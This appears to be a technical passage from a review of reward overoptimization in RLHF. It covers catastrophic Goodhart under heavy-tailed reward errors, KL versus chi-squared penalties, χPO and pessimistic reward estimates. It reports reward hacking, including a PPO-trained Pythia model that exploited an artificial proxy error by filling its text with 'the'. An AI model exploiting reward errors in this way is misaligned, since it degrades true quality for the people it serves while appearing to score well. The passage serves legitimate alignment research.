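The exact optimum is still fairly safe in this case. If U has range R, the optimal policy π_β makes no response more than e^(R/β) times as likely as the reference policy does, so average damage grows by at most that factor. Nearly optimal policies have no such limit. A policy π falls short of the best objective value by β·KL(π‖π_β), and V has a heavy lower tail under π_β as well. Theorem 1, applied with π_β as the starting point and −V as the reward, therefore gives policies whose true reward is as low as we like and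 whose objective value is below the best by as little as we like.

Large losses can occur without heavy tails. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) keep true reward between −1 and 1 and compare two baselines. The first is a policy chosen with no information, such as a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and does little harm. The second is a highly capable agent that optimizes an arbitrary reward and may rearrange the world into something worthless. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these baselines, and they give conditions under which a capable enough optimizer of a fixed, outcome-based proxy produces such an outcome.

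With V in that range, a KL budget limits the fall in true reward to √(2·KL), so a loss of 1 requires a KL divergence of at least half a nat. The catastrophes that Marklund and colleagues describe therefore cannot occur at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from a benign reference policy, whereas disasters caused by heavy-tailed errors can.

### Selecting the highest scores

Catastrophic Goodhart can also occur without a KL penalty, as in Kwa and colleagues' threshold model, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward U is at least t. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/P(U ≥ t)) nats, which becomes large as t grows, unlike the divergence of the policies in Theorem 1.

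Their Theorem 5 assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and that X is subexponential. The last condition is slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness. It says that when the sum of two independent copies of X is very large, usually just one of them is. The tail of V must also be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t: for some p > 1, t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero. Under these conditions,

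E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

A response with true reward v is P(X > t − v)/P(X > t) times as likely to pass the threshold t as one with true reward zero. If X is Pareto with exponent 3 and t = 100, a response with v = 3 is only 1.1 times as likely to pass, because a heavy tail falls slowly that far out. If X is standard normal, the same response is about e²⁹⁵ times as likely to pass.

The full proof must also rule out the other ways a response could pass the threshold t. Responses with very negative V are rare and need an even larger error to pass. Having both V and X moderately large requires two rare events at once. V is much less likely than X to come close to t on its own, because V has the lighter tail.

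When V is standard normal and X has this Pareto distribution, numerical integration gives:

| Threshold t | Reference responses kept | KL (nats) | Mean V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5% | 2.4 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 6.8 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | 0.03 |

Moderate selection helps a good deal, but further selection undoes nearly all of the benefit. By contrast, Theorem 6 shows that if the tail of X falls fast enough, as a normal tail does, and V is independent of X and has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit as selection increases.

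Kwa and colleagues checked both theorems by simulating best-of-n with n up to 65,536. They gave true reward V a standard deviation of 2 and, in all but one case, gave the error X a standard deviation of 1, so most of the proxy's variation came from true reward. With normal errors, true reward rose steadily with n. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then fell in all six combinations, and in five of them the decline began at n of about 100 to 1,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only 4 to 6 nats. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite, true reward never rose noticeably above zero.

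### When errors depend on true reward

The selection theorems have the same weak point as Theorem 4, which is that they assume independence. A commenter on the 2023 post observed that a smile normally indicates a happy person, but not in a world full of artificial smiling faces.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang first considered the case where the error X is independent of the true reward V. They measured the correlation between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring fraction α of options. When V is uniform between 0 and 1 and X is exponential, the correlation eventually becomes zero, and further selection neither helps nor hurts. When X follows a power law, the correlation turns negative, and average true reward falls back to its starting value. If both V and X follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail dominates, so a heavy-tailed error does no damage when true reward has an even heavier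 tail.

One suggested rule of thumb for power-law errors is that if the proxy and true reward have correlation ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. For ρ = 0.99, this threshold is the top 14%, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2 nats. The rule is not reliable in general. In one example from the same source, with two power laws, true reward began to decline only after selection about 16,000 times as strict as the rule suggests.

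If the error depends on V, the outcome can be far worse than no gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which −V is exponential and the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, but has a heavier tail where V is lower. Selecting for high U then favours the worst responses, because huge errors are more likely among them, and average true reward goes to minus infinity as selection gets stricter. This is consistent with Corollary 1, because V is light-tailed here and stricter selection uses more and more KL, so a fixed KL budget would still limit the loss.

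Feedback between a system and its users might produce heavy-tailed errors. In a small simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose a recommender using a proxy that underestimates how addictive its content is. The proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction across randomly drawn recommenders, but the recommender with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best one reached 56,539. They call this result suggestive but not compelling, which is fair for a toy model whose parameters they chose.

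Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, do not assume that true reward V and error X are independent. They call the Goodhart effect benign if the proxy stops correlating with true reward but true reward still reaches its maximum, weak if true reward stays below some limit, and strong if it falls to its minimum. When V and X are jointly normal and V has the larger variance, the effect is benign whatever their correlation.

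Majka and El-Mhamdi give a strong heavy-tailed example. True reward V is exponential with mean 1, and the error tends to be largest when V is close to zero. As the threshold m rises, average true reward falls towards zero like (η/m)^(b−1), where η is a scale and a larger b means a lighter-tailed error. They conclude that the harm gets worse as the tail gets lighter.

That conclusion depends on measuring optimization by the threshold m. The fraction of responses above m also shrinks like (η/m)^(b−1), so selecting the top fraction α leaves an average true reward of about α for every b. At a given KL divergence, the weight of the tail makes no difference in this example, and the loss of true reward comes entirely from the dependence between V and X.

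### Would training find these policies?

One objection is that real rewards are bounded, though they may still be heavy-tailed for practical purposes. How much a bound helps depends on the penalty coefficient β, because responses with a proxy reward r above the typical level can dominate the optimal policy even if their reference probability is only about e^(−r/β). With heavy tails, some responses meet this condition at every β. A bound rules them all out only if β is large enough relative to the highest rewards the proxy can give. At β = 0.1, for example, a reward advantage of 10 is enough for responses with a reference probability of 1 in 10⁴³ to dominate.

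A more serious objection is that Theorem 1 shows only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues accept this. They describe the low-KL policies as one of many families that score well, and say the outcome depends on training dynamics. They think proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case true reward could grow too.

A policy that exploits heavy-tailed errors is also hard to find, because reinforcement learning usually learns from responses that the model has sampled. The policy at t = 100,000 in the first table relies on responses that the reference policy gives once in 10¹⁵ samples, so imitating it with occasional best-of-n sampling would require an n of about 10¹⁵. Training could still get there in stages if learning to give responses with somewhat higher rewards makes responses with much higher rewards more likely. Developers could then notice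 the extreme rewards in their training logs, even if the finished policy looked normal.

Kwa and colleagues consider catastrophic Goodhart more likely under some objectives than others. If training maximizes a bounded function of average proxy reward, minus the KL divergence, a policy can bring the bounded function close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence. Every near-optimal policy must then stay close to the reference policy, so the true utility V can barely improve if it is light-tailed.

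They also expect little gain in true reward under a fixed KL budget. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the proxy and how extreme the exploits are. The more extreme the exploits, the less reason there is to use KL on quality. A rough calculation supports this. Let true reward V be standard normal and the error X an independent Pareto variable with exponent 3, and divide a budget of 4 nats between raising the mean of V and giving responses with X above s. Raising the mean of V by v takes v²/2 nats, and each unit of probability moved above s adds about 1.5s to proxy reward for about 3·log s nats. An extra nat adds the same proxy reward either way when v is about 2·log(s)/s. This gives v = 0.09 for s = 100 and v = 0.0002 for s = 100,000, whereas using the whole budget on V would raise its mean by 2.8.

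With a fixed β, by contrast, the penalty per nat stays the same as exploits yield more reward, so the best v is 1/β for every s and the gain in true reward remains. This somewhat supports the hope that both terms grow together, but the result relies on independence. It also does not apply to implementations that adjust β during training to keep the KL near a target, because these behave more like a budget.

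Kwa and colleagues tested such a KL target by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and created the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed error based on how often a response contained the word "the". The proxy reward passed one billion, and late in training the model produced text full of "the". The run shows that training can find and exploit an extreme error despite a KL target, at least when the exploit is this easy to discover and nobody clips the rewards. It does not reproduce the policies of Theorem 1, which would answer normally almost every time. Kwa and colleagues also had to add the heavy tail themselves, because the reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed.

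## The case that a KL penalty is too weak when data coverage is partial

Training against a learned reward can also fail when no reward or error is extreme. Huang and colleagues assume that every reward lies in a bounded range, that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that the true reward is among the candidates the reward model could learn. Overoptimization still occurs, because the reward model is accurate only on the kinds of response in its data and a KL penalty penalizes the policy too little for producing other kinds. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to the algorithm's poor use of the preference data, rather than to a lack of information in the data. Their case is strong against a KL penalty used alone, but weaker against one combined with a cautious estimate of the reward.

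### How far a reward model's accuracy carries

Let ε² be the average of X², the squared reward error, over responses from the reference policy. More preference comparisons make it smaller. The tuned policy's average error is a reweighted version of the same quantity, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits it:

E_π[|X|] = E_ref[w·|X|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²]·E_ref[X²]) = √(C^π·ε²).

Huang and colleagues' version uses errors in reward differences, because comparisons reveal only those differences. The coverage coefficient C^π, which equals 1 + χ², measures how well accuracy on the reference policy's responses carries over to the tuned policy.

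KL is a much poorer guide because it depends on the density ratio only through its logarithm. Suppose the reward model gives a proxy advantage of Δ to a set of bad responses with total reference probability 1/n, which is too rare for n comparisons to estimate their reward reliably. A policy that produces only those responses can have a KL divergence of only log n nats from the reference. The penalty therefore prevents this shift only while its coefficient β is above roughly Δ/log n, and this threshold barely falls as n grows.

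Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers the largest density ratio the best policy can reach from about e^(R/β) to the order of 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the rewards. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is a drop from about 22,000 to about 11.

### Single-policy and all-policy concentrability

A single-policy guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy we want to match, while an all-policy guarantee depends on how well they cover the worst-covered policy that training could produce. Suppose a reference policy gives a sound answer half the time and a certain bizarre answer once in ten billion samples. A policy that always gives the sound answer has a coverage coefficient of 2, while one that always gives the bizarre answer has a coefficient of ten billion. A single-policy guarantee needs only a modest dataset to ensure that we can match the sound policy. An all-policy guarantee also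 requires enough data to judge the bizarre answer, even though nobody wants the model to give it.

This is why a single-policy guarantee implies robustness. An algorithm that favored the bizarre answer because of a mistaken high score would fail to match the sound policy, so it could not have the guarantee. Algorithms that simply maximize a learned reward usually have only the all-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that this holds for both PPO-based RLHF and DPO when policies have a simple linear form.

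### Four responses and a wrong reward model

A small example from Huang and colleagues has one prompt and four possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/(2n), 1/(2n) and (n − 2)/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. There are two candidate reward models, which differ only in which of the two rare responses they consider excellent. With n = 10, and with the wrong candidate chosen, the numbers are:

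| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀, decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁, excellent | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| a₂, bad but overrated | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| a₃, bad and common | 40% | 0 | 0 |

Ten comparisons involve twenty responses, and the chance that none of them is a₁ or a₂ is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. In that case both candidates fit the data equally well, and training may select the wrong one. As the number of comparisons n grows, the rare responses become rarer, so the chance approaches 13.5% rather than zero.

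No algorithm can hope to match a policy that always answers a₁, since the data say nothing about it. But the data do show that a₀ beats a₃, and always answering a₀ has a coverage coefficient of only 2 and earns 0.5. The next table compares a KL penalty of β·KL with the mixed penalty β·(χ²/2 + KL), which Huang and colleagues use in their χPO algorithm:

| Penalty | β | a₀ | a₂ | KL (nats) | Mean true reward |
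|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | – | 50.0% | 5.0% | 0 | 0.300 |
| KL | 0.5 | 62.4% | 17.0% | 0.18 | 0.335 |
| KL | 0.2 | 43.6% | 53.2% | 1.11 | 0.222 |
| KL | 0.1 | 6.3% | 93.7% | 2.61 | 0.032 |
| mixed | 0.5 | 59.3% | 8.9% | 0.04 | 0.332 |
| mixed | 0.2 | 69.6% | 15.5% | 0.24 | 0.365 |
| mixed | 0.1 | 72.3% | 25.9% | 0.63 | 0.364 |

At β = 0.1, the KL-penalized policy nearly always gives the bad response and earns about a tenth of the reference policy's reward. The mixed-penalty policy at the same β does better than the reference policy, even though it uses the same wrong reward model as the KL-penalized policy.

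The mixed penalty is stronger than the KL penalty at the same β, so comparing them at equal β is not quite fair. But when both policies move 0.63 nats from the reference, the KL-penalized one earns only 0.29, compared with 0.364 under the mixed penalty, so the shape of the penalty matters as well as its strength. Under a KL penalty, a₂ becomes more likely than a₀ once β falls below 1/(2·log n), which is 0.22 here. Under the mixed penalty, β must fall below about 0.04, or about 1/(2n) for large n.

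The example also reproduces a puzzling effect of DPO training, which often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the dataset. At β = 0.1, a₀ falls from 50% to 6% and a₃ from 40% to 0.03%, because nearly all the probability moves to a response outside the dataset.

### How fast the best achievable error shrinks

A developer who chose β well would avoid most of this damage. With ten comparisons, the best KL-penalized policy in the example (β = 0.56) earns 0.335, modestly less than the 0.373 earned by the best mixed-penalty policy (β = 0.14).

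This example does not prove the stronger claim, which concerns large n. With β = 1/log n, the KL-penalized policy falls short of always answering a₀ by about 1/(√n + 2). This gap shrinks as fast as the general guarantee Huang and colleagues prove for χPO.

To rule out every choice of β, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which both reward models are correct. On this prompt, a₀ has a true reward of 0.35/log n and all other responses have a reward of zero. If β is below 1/(2·log n), the policy overoptimizes on the first prompt, as before. If β is above that value, the penalty outweighs a₀'s small advantage on the second prompt enough that the policy chooses a₀ at most two-thirds of the time. The same β applies to both prompts, so whenever training picks the wrong reward model, the shortfall is at least of order 1/log n.

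With a million comparisons and the best β, a KL-penalized policy earns 0.0057 less reward than one that always answers a₀. A trillion comparisons would reduce this shortfall only to 0.0024. With the mixed penalty and β = 1/√n, the shortfall at a million comparisons is 0.00006. The shortfall shrinks faster under the mixed penalty as comparisons increase, but even 0.0057 is only about half a percent of the reward range. In this construction, a KL-penalized policy loses a lot of reward only when someone sets β too low, which is easy to do without a trusted measure of true reward.

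### A limit that no algorithm escapes

Some loss is unavoidable, because the data really do leave some questions open. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider any algorithm that knows the reference policy and a reward model with mean squared error ε² but never observes the true reward. For any coverage level C of at least 16 that some policy attains, they prove that there is a true reward, a reward model with that error and a comparison policy with coverage coefficient at most C for which the algorithm falls short by at least

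¼·√(C·ε²).

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Take two separate sets of responses, each with reference probability 1/C, and let the reward model score every response zero. In truth, the responses in one of the sets are worth h = ε√C and all others are worth nothing. The reward model's mean squared error is then h²/C = ε², as required. The algorithm cannot tell which set is the valuable one, so in one of the two possible worlds it gives that set at most half its probability and loses at least h/2. (This requires h to fit within the range of the reward.)

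If the reward model's typical error is 0.1, an algorithm may have to fall 0.1 short of a policy with C = 16 and 0.25 short of one with C = 100. This lower bound has the same form as the Cauchy-Schwarz limit, so a guarantee that depends on the comparison policy's coverage is the best provable, apart from constants. The bound applies to every method, with or without a KL penalty, and using the wrong penalty can add further loss.

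### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, agree that the KL penalty inside DPO does not prevent overoptimization. They keep the penalty and make the reward pessimistic instead. Their theoretical algorithm chooses the policy that does best against an adversarial reward model r:

maximize over π the minimum over r of η·(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r).

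Here L(r) is the usual preference loss, η is a weight, and "base" is a baseline policy that the data cover well. The adversary tries to give π a low reward, but the loss term penalizes it for contradicting the comparisons. It can therefore lower rewards freely only where the data provide little information.

In the four-response example, when the data cannot separate the two reward models, the adversary can always choose the one in which the rare response the policy favours is worthless. At β = 0.1, the policy's best strategy is therefore to answer a₀ 83% of the time and split most of the rest equally between a₁ and a₂. This earns 0.498, against 0.032 for the same KL penalty without the adversary. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that with β = 1/√n the shortfall in true reward shrinks like 1/√n, with a factor that depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy.

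Solving a maximin problem over language models is impractical, so they swap the order and let the adversary choose first. The best policy for a given reward then has the familiar exponential form, and the whole problem collapses to one loss:

DPO loss − ηβ·E_base[log π(y|x)].

The added term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the baseline's responses. For example, suppose there are three responses and a single comparison, in which the first beat the second. DPO can minimize its loss by giving the second response zero probability, regardless of how the rest is divided between the first response and the third, which could be terrible. The SFT term pushes that probability toward the first response.

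In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) derive almost the same loss in a different way. They fit the reward model with a penalty on the reward that the best policy under that model could earn, which discourages optimistic reward estimates. The resulting loss is the DPO loss plus a forward KL term that pulls the policy towards a fixed calibration policy. They prove guarantees for linear reward models. Huang and colleagues place a third method, by Fisch and colleagues (2024), in the same family.

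The dispute is about swapping the minimum and maximum. The swap is valid if the set of reward models is convex or nearly so, meaning roughly that a blend of two candidates is also a candidate. Linear models satisfy this, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because the average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any single network of that size.

Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without convexity. Their example has only two candidates, and the data do not distinguish them. The SFT term does not either, because the candidates' policies match in the probabilities they give a₀ and a₃, and the reference policy makes a₁ and a₂ equally likely. DPO with the SFT term may therefore return the same bad policy as plain DPO, however large η is. Imitating the preferred responses in the dataset, as Liu and colleagues do in their experiments, would not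 distinguish the candidates either, since those responses are all a₀ or a₃.

Adding the average of the two reward models as another candidate would fix the problem. The average scores a₀, a₁ and a₂ at 0.5 each, the SFT term would select it, and the policy would earn 0.498 again. The counterexample proves that the guarantee does not extend to arbitrary reward models, but it does not show that the method fails for large networks, which are flexible enough that something close to such an average may often exist.

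The experiments are inconclusive. Liu and colleagues trained two chat models of about 7 billion parameters with and without the SFT term. GPT-4 preferred the versions trained with it 56% and 54% of the time, on 150 examples each. These margins are too small to rule out chance. Scores on two chat benchmarks also rose slightly. The SFT term kept the probability of preferred responses higher during training, which is expected because it directly optimizes that probability.

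### A KL penalty with a pessimistic reward

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct reply to the claim that KL is too weak. Its method estimates the reward from data, subtracts an uncertainty margin from each response's score, and then applies the standard KL-penalized formula. The margin is large for a response if two candidate reward models can score it differently while scoring typical reference responses similarly. In the four-response example, the two candidates differ by 1 on each rare response. After 1 is subtracted from both scores, the KL-penalized policy answers a₀ 99% of the time at β = 0.1 and earns 0.497.

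Their main theorem shows that the number of samples needed to come within δ of the KL-penalized objective's maximum grows like 1/(βδ) times a single-policy coverage coefficient, up to logarithmic factors. (They write this rate as Õ(1/ε).) Learning to maximize reward without the penalty usually takes on the order of 1/δ² samples. The faster rate comes from the curvature of the penalized objective. Near the maximum, a small change in the policy lowers the objective roughly in proportion to the square of that change, so the loss is proportional to the squared reward error, which shrinks like 1/n with n samples.

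The loss is at most 1/β times the average squared error in the estimated rewards under some policy between the learned one and the optimal one. Without pessimism, the data may cover that intermediate policy badly. If the estimated rewards are never too high, moving from the optimal policy towards the learned one takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is then greatest under the optimal policy, so only that policy needs good coverage. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion to coverage in the worst case, so the dependence is not an artefact of their method.

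Penalties with more curvature than KL need neither pessimism nor a coverage condition. Let w be a response's probability under the tuned policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. KL comes from f(w) = w·log w, whose second derivative, 1/w, shrinks as the tuned policy makes a response more likely, while chi-squared comes from (w − 1)², whose second derivative is constant. For any penalty whose curvature stays above a fixed positive level, Zhao and colleagues bound the loss by a multiple of the squared error under the reference policy, which is what the data measure. In their simulations and a test on handwritten digits, changing the coverage shifted the results under a KL penalty but made little difference under chi-squared once there were enough data.

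These results do not contradict those of Huang and colleagues, because the two groups measure success differently. Zhao and colleagues score a policy by the penalized objective, whereas Huang and colleagues score it by true reward. A policy within δ of the best penalized value has a true reward of at least

E_π[V] − β·D(π‖π_ref) − δ

for every comparison policy π, where D is whichever divergence the penalty uses. To bring the total shortfall in true reward down to g, both β·D and δ must be of order g. Substituting these values into 1/(βδ) gives D/g², so the fast rate disappears. With chi-squared, D is C^π − 1, and the number of samples is about C^π/g², which is the single-policy rate that Huang and colleagues obtain for χPO. The coverage requirement has only moved from the sample count into the penalty.

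Another difference for KL is that the theorem of Zhao and colleagues requires good coverage of the policy that maximizes the penalized objective under the true reward. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, that policy answers a₁ 94% of the time and has a coverage coefficient of 17.5. Huang and colleagues want a guarantee relative to any well-covered policy, including the one that always answers a₀, which has a coefficient of 2.

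So a KL penalty can be part of a method that is robust to poor coverage, provided something else supplies the pessimism. The uncertainty margin is difficult to compute because it requires a search over pairs of reward models, which for neural networks means relying on heuristics. The best argument for a chi-squared penalty is that it is easier to compute, since it needs only density ratios, which a language model already provides.

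A forward KL penalty also needs pessimism. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves the first rates of order 1/δ for this penalty under single-policy coverage. The result again uses a pessimistic reward and is measured by the penalized objective. In the four-response example, a forward KL penalty with β = 0.1 and no pessimism puts 86% of the probability on the bad response and earns 0.05.

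## How chi-squared preference optimization works and what it guarantees

χPO differs from DPO by one added term in the loss. Huang and colleagues prove that this is enough for a comparison guarantee: with enough preference data, the tuned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The guarantee holds for bounded rewards and for data drawn from the reference policy, and its constants are too large for it to promise anything at realistic dataset sizes. The proof is still useful, because it shows why a chi-squared penalty can offset the errors of a learned reward when a KL penalty cannot.

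### From DPO to χPO

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. For a response with reward V and density ratio w, that formula gives

V = β·log w + β·log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term β·log Z cancels. The best policy therefore implies that judges prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(β·log w₁ − β·log w₂). DPO adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the judges' actual choices. For a preferred response with density ratio w_c and a rejected one with density ratio w_r, its loss is

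−log σ(β·log w_c − β·log w_r).

The quantity β·log w acts as the policy's implicit reward.

The same trick works for many other penalties. Suppose the penalty is β·E_ref[f(w)] for a convex function f. Adding a little probability to a response changes the objective at the rate V − β·f′(w). At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every response the policy gives, since otherwise moving probability between responses would improve the objective. So V = β·f′(w) + constant. For KL, f′(w) = log w + 1, which recovers DPO.

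For the chi-squared penalty β·χ²/2, f′(w) = w − 1, and the trick fails. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives the solution as

w = max(0, (V − λ)/β),

where λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. Any response with a reward below λ gets probability zero. In the three-response example from the first section, where A, B and C score 0, 1 and 4, this penalty with β = 0.25 puts the threshold at 0.45. The policy gives B 86% of the time, C 14% of the time and A never. It would be the same policy if A scored 0.4 or −100, so nobody could recover A's reward from it, and the formula V = β·f′(w) + constant does not hold for A.

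Huang and colleagues repair this by adding the KL penalty back, for a total penalty of β·(χ²/2 + KL). The derivative becomes

φ(w) = w + log w.

As w approaches zero, log w goes to minus infinity, so the optimal policy never reduces a response's probability all the way to zero. With the mixed penalty, A keeps a probability of 12% in the example, and every response's reward can again be recovered from the policy, up to a constant. This is the KL term's only role. Huang and colleagues show that φ(w) = w + γ·log w gives nearly the same guarantee for any γ greater than 0 and at most 1.

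### The loss for one preference pair

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and R. The χPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(clip[β·φ(w_c) − β·φ(w_r)]),

where the clip limits the difference to the interval from −2R to 2R. True reward differences never exceed R, so the clip does not prevent the policy from representing them. It stops training from gaining anything by making an implicit reward difference more extreme than 2R.

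Here are the two losses for R = 1 and β = 0.1:

| w, preferred | w, rejected | DPO difference | DPO loss | χPO difference | χPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 2 (clipped from 3.36) | 0.13 |

When the preferred response is 30 times as likely as under the reference policy, DPO still pushes its probability up strongly, while χPO does not push it up at all. To represent a reward difference of 1 when the rejected response is half as likely as under the reference policy, DPO must raise the preferred response's probability to 11,000 times its reference value, compared with only 7.8 times for χPO.

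The added term matters much less when probabilities fall. For small w, φ(w) is close to log w, so χPO can represent a low reward only by making a response very rare, much as DPO does.

The linear term can become very large for long responses. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely, while the logarithm of its density ratio is only 9.8. Huang and colleagues report that the density ratios sometimes made training unstable. In their experiments, they raised the ratio to a power of 1/4 or 1 and clipped the logarithm of the result at 20. A power below 1 corresponds to a penalty between KL and chi-squared. They state that similar guarantees hold for this penalty, with slower improvement as data accumulate, but they do not write out the proof.

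### The cap on density ratios

The cap on density ratios from the previous section has a short proof. At the optimum under the mixed penalty, V = β·φ(w) + c for some constant c. Average both sides over responses from the reference policy. The left side is at least 0. On the right, the average of w is exactly 1 and the average of log w is at most 0, so c is at least −β. Therefore φ(w) ≤ 1 + R/β, and since w ≤ φ(w) whenever w is at least 1,

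w ≤ 1 + R/β.

Under a KL penalty, the same reasoning gives only w ≤ e^(R/β). For R = 1, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the chi-squared cap from 11 to 101 and the KL cap from about 22,000 to about 10⁴³.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in 22,000 samples, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 and everything else 0. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalized policy gives this response half the time, while the mixed-penalty policy gives it about 0.04% of the time.

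The cap applies equally to good responses. If the rare response really is excellent, χPO still produces it only 0.04% of the time. Pessimism has this drawback when the penalty depends only on density ratios, because a policy cannot make large gains from responses that the reference policy almost never produces, even if the reward model is right about them.

Huang and colleagues call the resulting policy "heavy-tailed" because its probabilities rise only about linearly with reward, which keeps them more spread out than under KL. This use of the term is unrelated to heavy-tailed reward errors.

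### The main theorem

Theorem 3.1 concerns the difference in average true reward between any comparison policy π* and the policy π̂ that χPO returns. Let C be the coverage coefficient of π*, and define

s = B·e^(2R)·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of preference pairs, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose among, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. B is the largest implicit reward difference that any of those policies assigns to two responses (Huang and colleagues call it V_max). With probability at least 1 − δ, every comparison policy satisfies

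E_π*[V] − E_π̂[V] ≤ constant × (s·√C + β·C + s²/β).

The first term is the error in judging the comparison policy from limited data, which grows when the data cover that policy poorly. The second, β·C, is bias, because the penalty keeps the tuned policy from reaching π* even if the learned reward is perfect. The third, s²/β, is the loss from overoptimization, which a stronger penalty reduces.

Setting β = s/√C makes all three terms equal to s·√C. The number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of g then grows like C/g². This is a single-policy guarantee because it does not depend on the coverage of other policies.

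The constants are very large. The appendix gives an explicit constant of 68 for a well-chosen β. With R = 1 and B = 2, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 against a policy with C = 2 takes about 200 million comparisons for each unit of log(|Π|/δ). Counting every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters as a separate policy makes log|Π| about 11 billion. Huang and colleagues' summarization experiment trained on 92,900 pairs. The theorem therefore helps explain how the shortfall changes with coverage and data, but it gives no usable number for a real training run.

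### How the penalty cancels the error

The proof treats χPO as if it had trained a reward model, r̂ = β·φ(π̂/π_ref). Minimizing the χPO loss is the same as fitting r̂ to the judges' choices by maximum likelihood. Standard results for maximum likelihood then bound ε², the average squared error in the clipped reward difference between two responses drawn from π_ref, by a constant multiple of R²·e^(4R)·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

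That accuracy has to carry over to policies that give different responses. A transfer lemma shows that when one response comes from π and the other from the reference policy, the average error in their reward difference is at most

(2B/R)·√((1 + χ²(π‖π_ref))·ε²).

The square root comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz argument in the previous section. The factor 2B/R accounts for the difference between clipped and unclipped rewards. Up to a constant, the whole expression is s·√C^π.

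The next step is that π̂ is the best policy for its own implicit reward under the mixed penalty. This follows from the definition of r̂, because r̂ − β·φ(w) is zero for every response and no shift of probability can improve the objective. So π̂ scores at least as well as π* on the penalized objective with reward r̂. Write D for the mixed divergence χ²/2 + KL from the reference policy. Measuring all rewards relative to their averages under the reference policy,

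E_π*[V] − E_π̂[V] ≤ {E_π*[V − r̂] + β·D(π*)} + {E_π̂[r̂ − V] − β·D(π̂)}.

The first bracket depends only on the comparison policy, and the transfer lemma bounds it by about s·√C + β·C. The second bracket is the greater risk, because π̂ may have moved towards responses whose rewards r̂ overestimates. The lemma bounds this overestimate by about s·√C^π̂, which could be very large. But the penalty subtracts at least β·(C^π̂ − 1)/2, which grows linearly in C^π̂ and so eventually exceeds the square-root term. The difference is at most s²/(2β) + β/2, whatever policy training produces.

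For s = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this limit is 0.13. The KL penalty provides no such limit. A policy confined to a set of responses with total reference probability 1 in 10,000 has a coverage coefficient of 10,000, so the lemma's bound on the overestimate is 5, more than the whole range of rewards when R = 1. The KL penalty for this policy is 0.09, while the chi-squared penalty is 50.

### Choosing β

With s = 0.01 and a comparison policy with C = 4, the best choice is β = 0.005, which makes each of the three terms 0.02. If β is ten times larger, bias rises to 0.2 and overoptimization falls to 0.002. If β is ten times smaller, the two values swap. Either change raises the total from 0.06 to 0.22.

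The best β depends on C, which measures how well the data cover the best policy worth matching and isn't known in advance. Setting β = s doesn't require knowing C, but the shortfall then grows like s·C. For C = 100, the total is 1.11, compared with 0.30 for the best β.

Huang and colleagues also prove that when the candidate policies come from a set of bounded reward models, a single β achieves the better rate for all comparison policies at once. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to find this β from data, since it depends on the true reward and the coverage of every policy. A developer would still have to try several values of β and compare the results using a trusted measure of quality.

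### What the theorem assumes

This theorem concerns partial coverage with bounded rewards and does not address heavy-tailed rewards. Its assumptions rule out Kwa and colleagues' catastrophic case, in which proxy reward grows without limit. If R is infinite, the density-ratio cap and the bound on the shortfall are infinite too.

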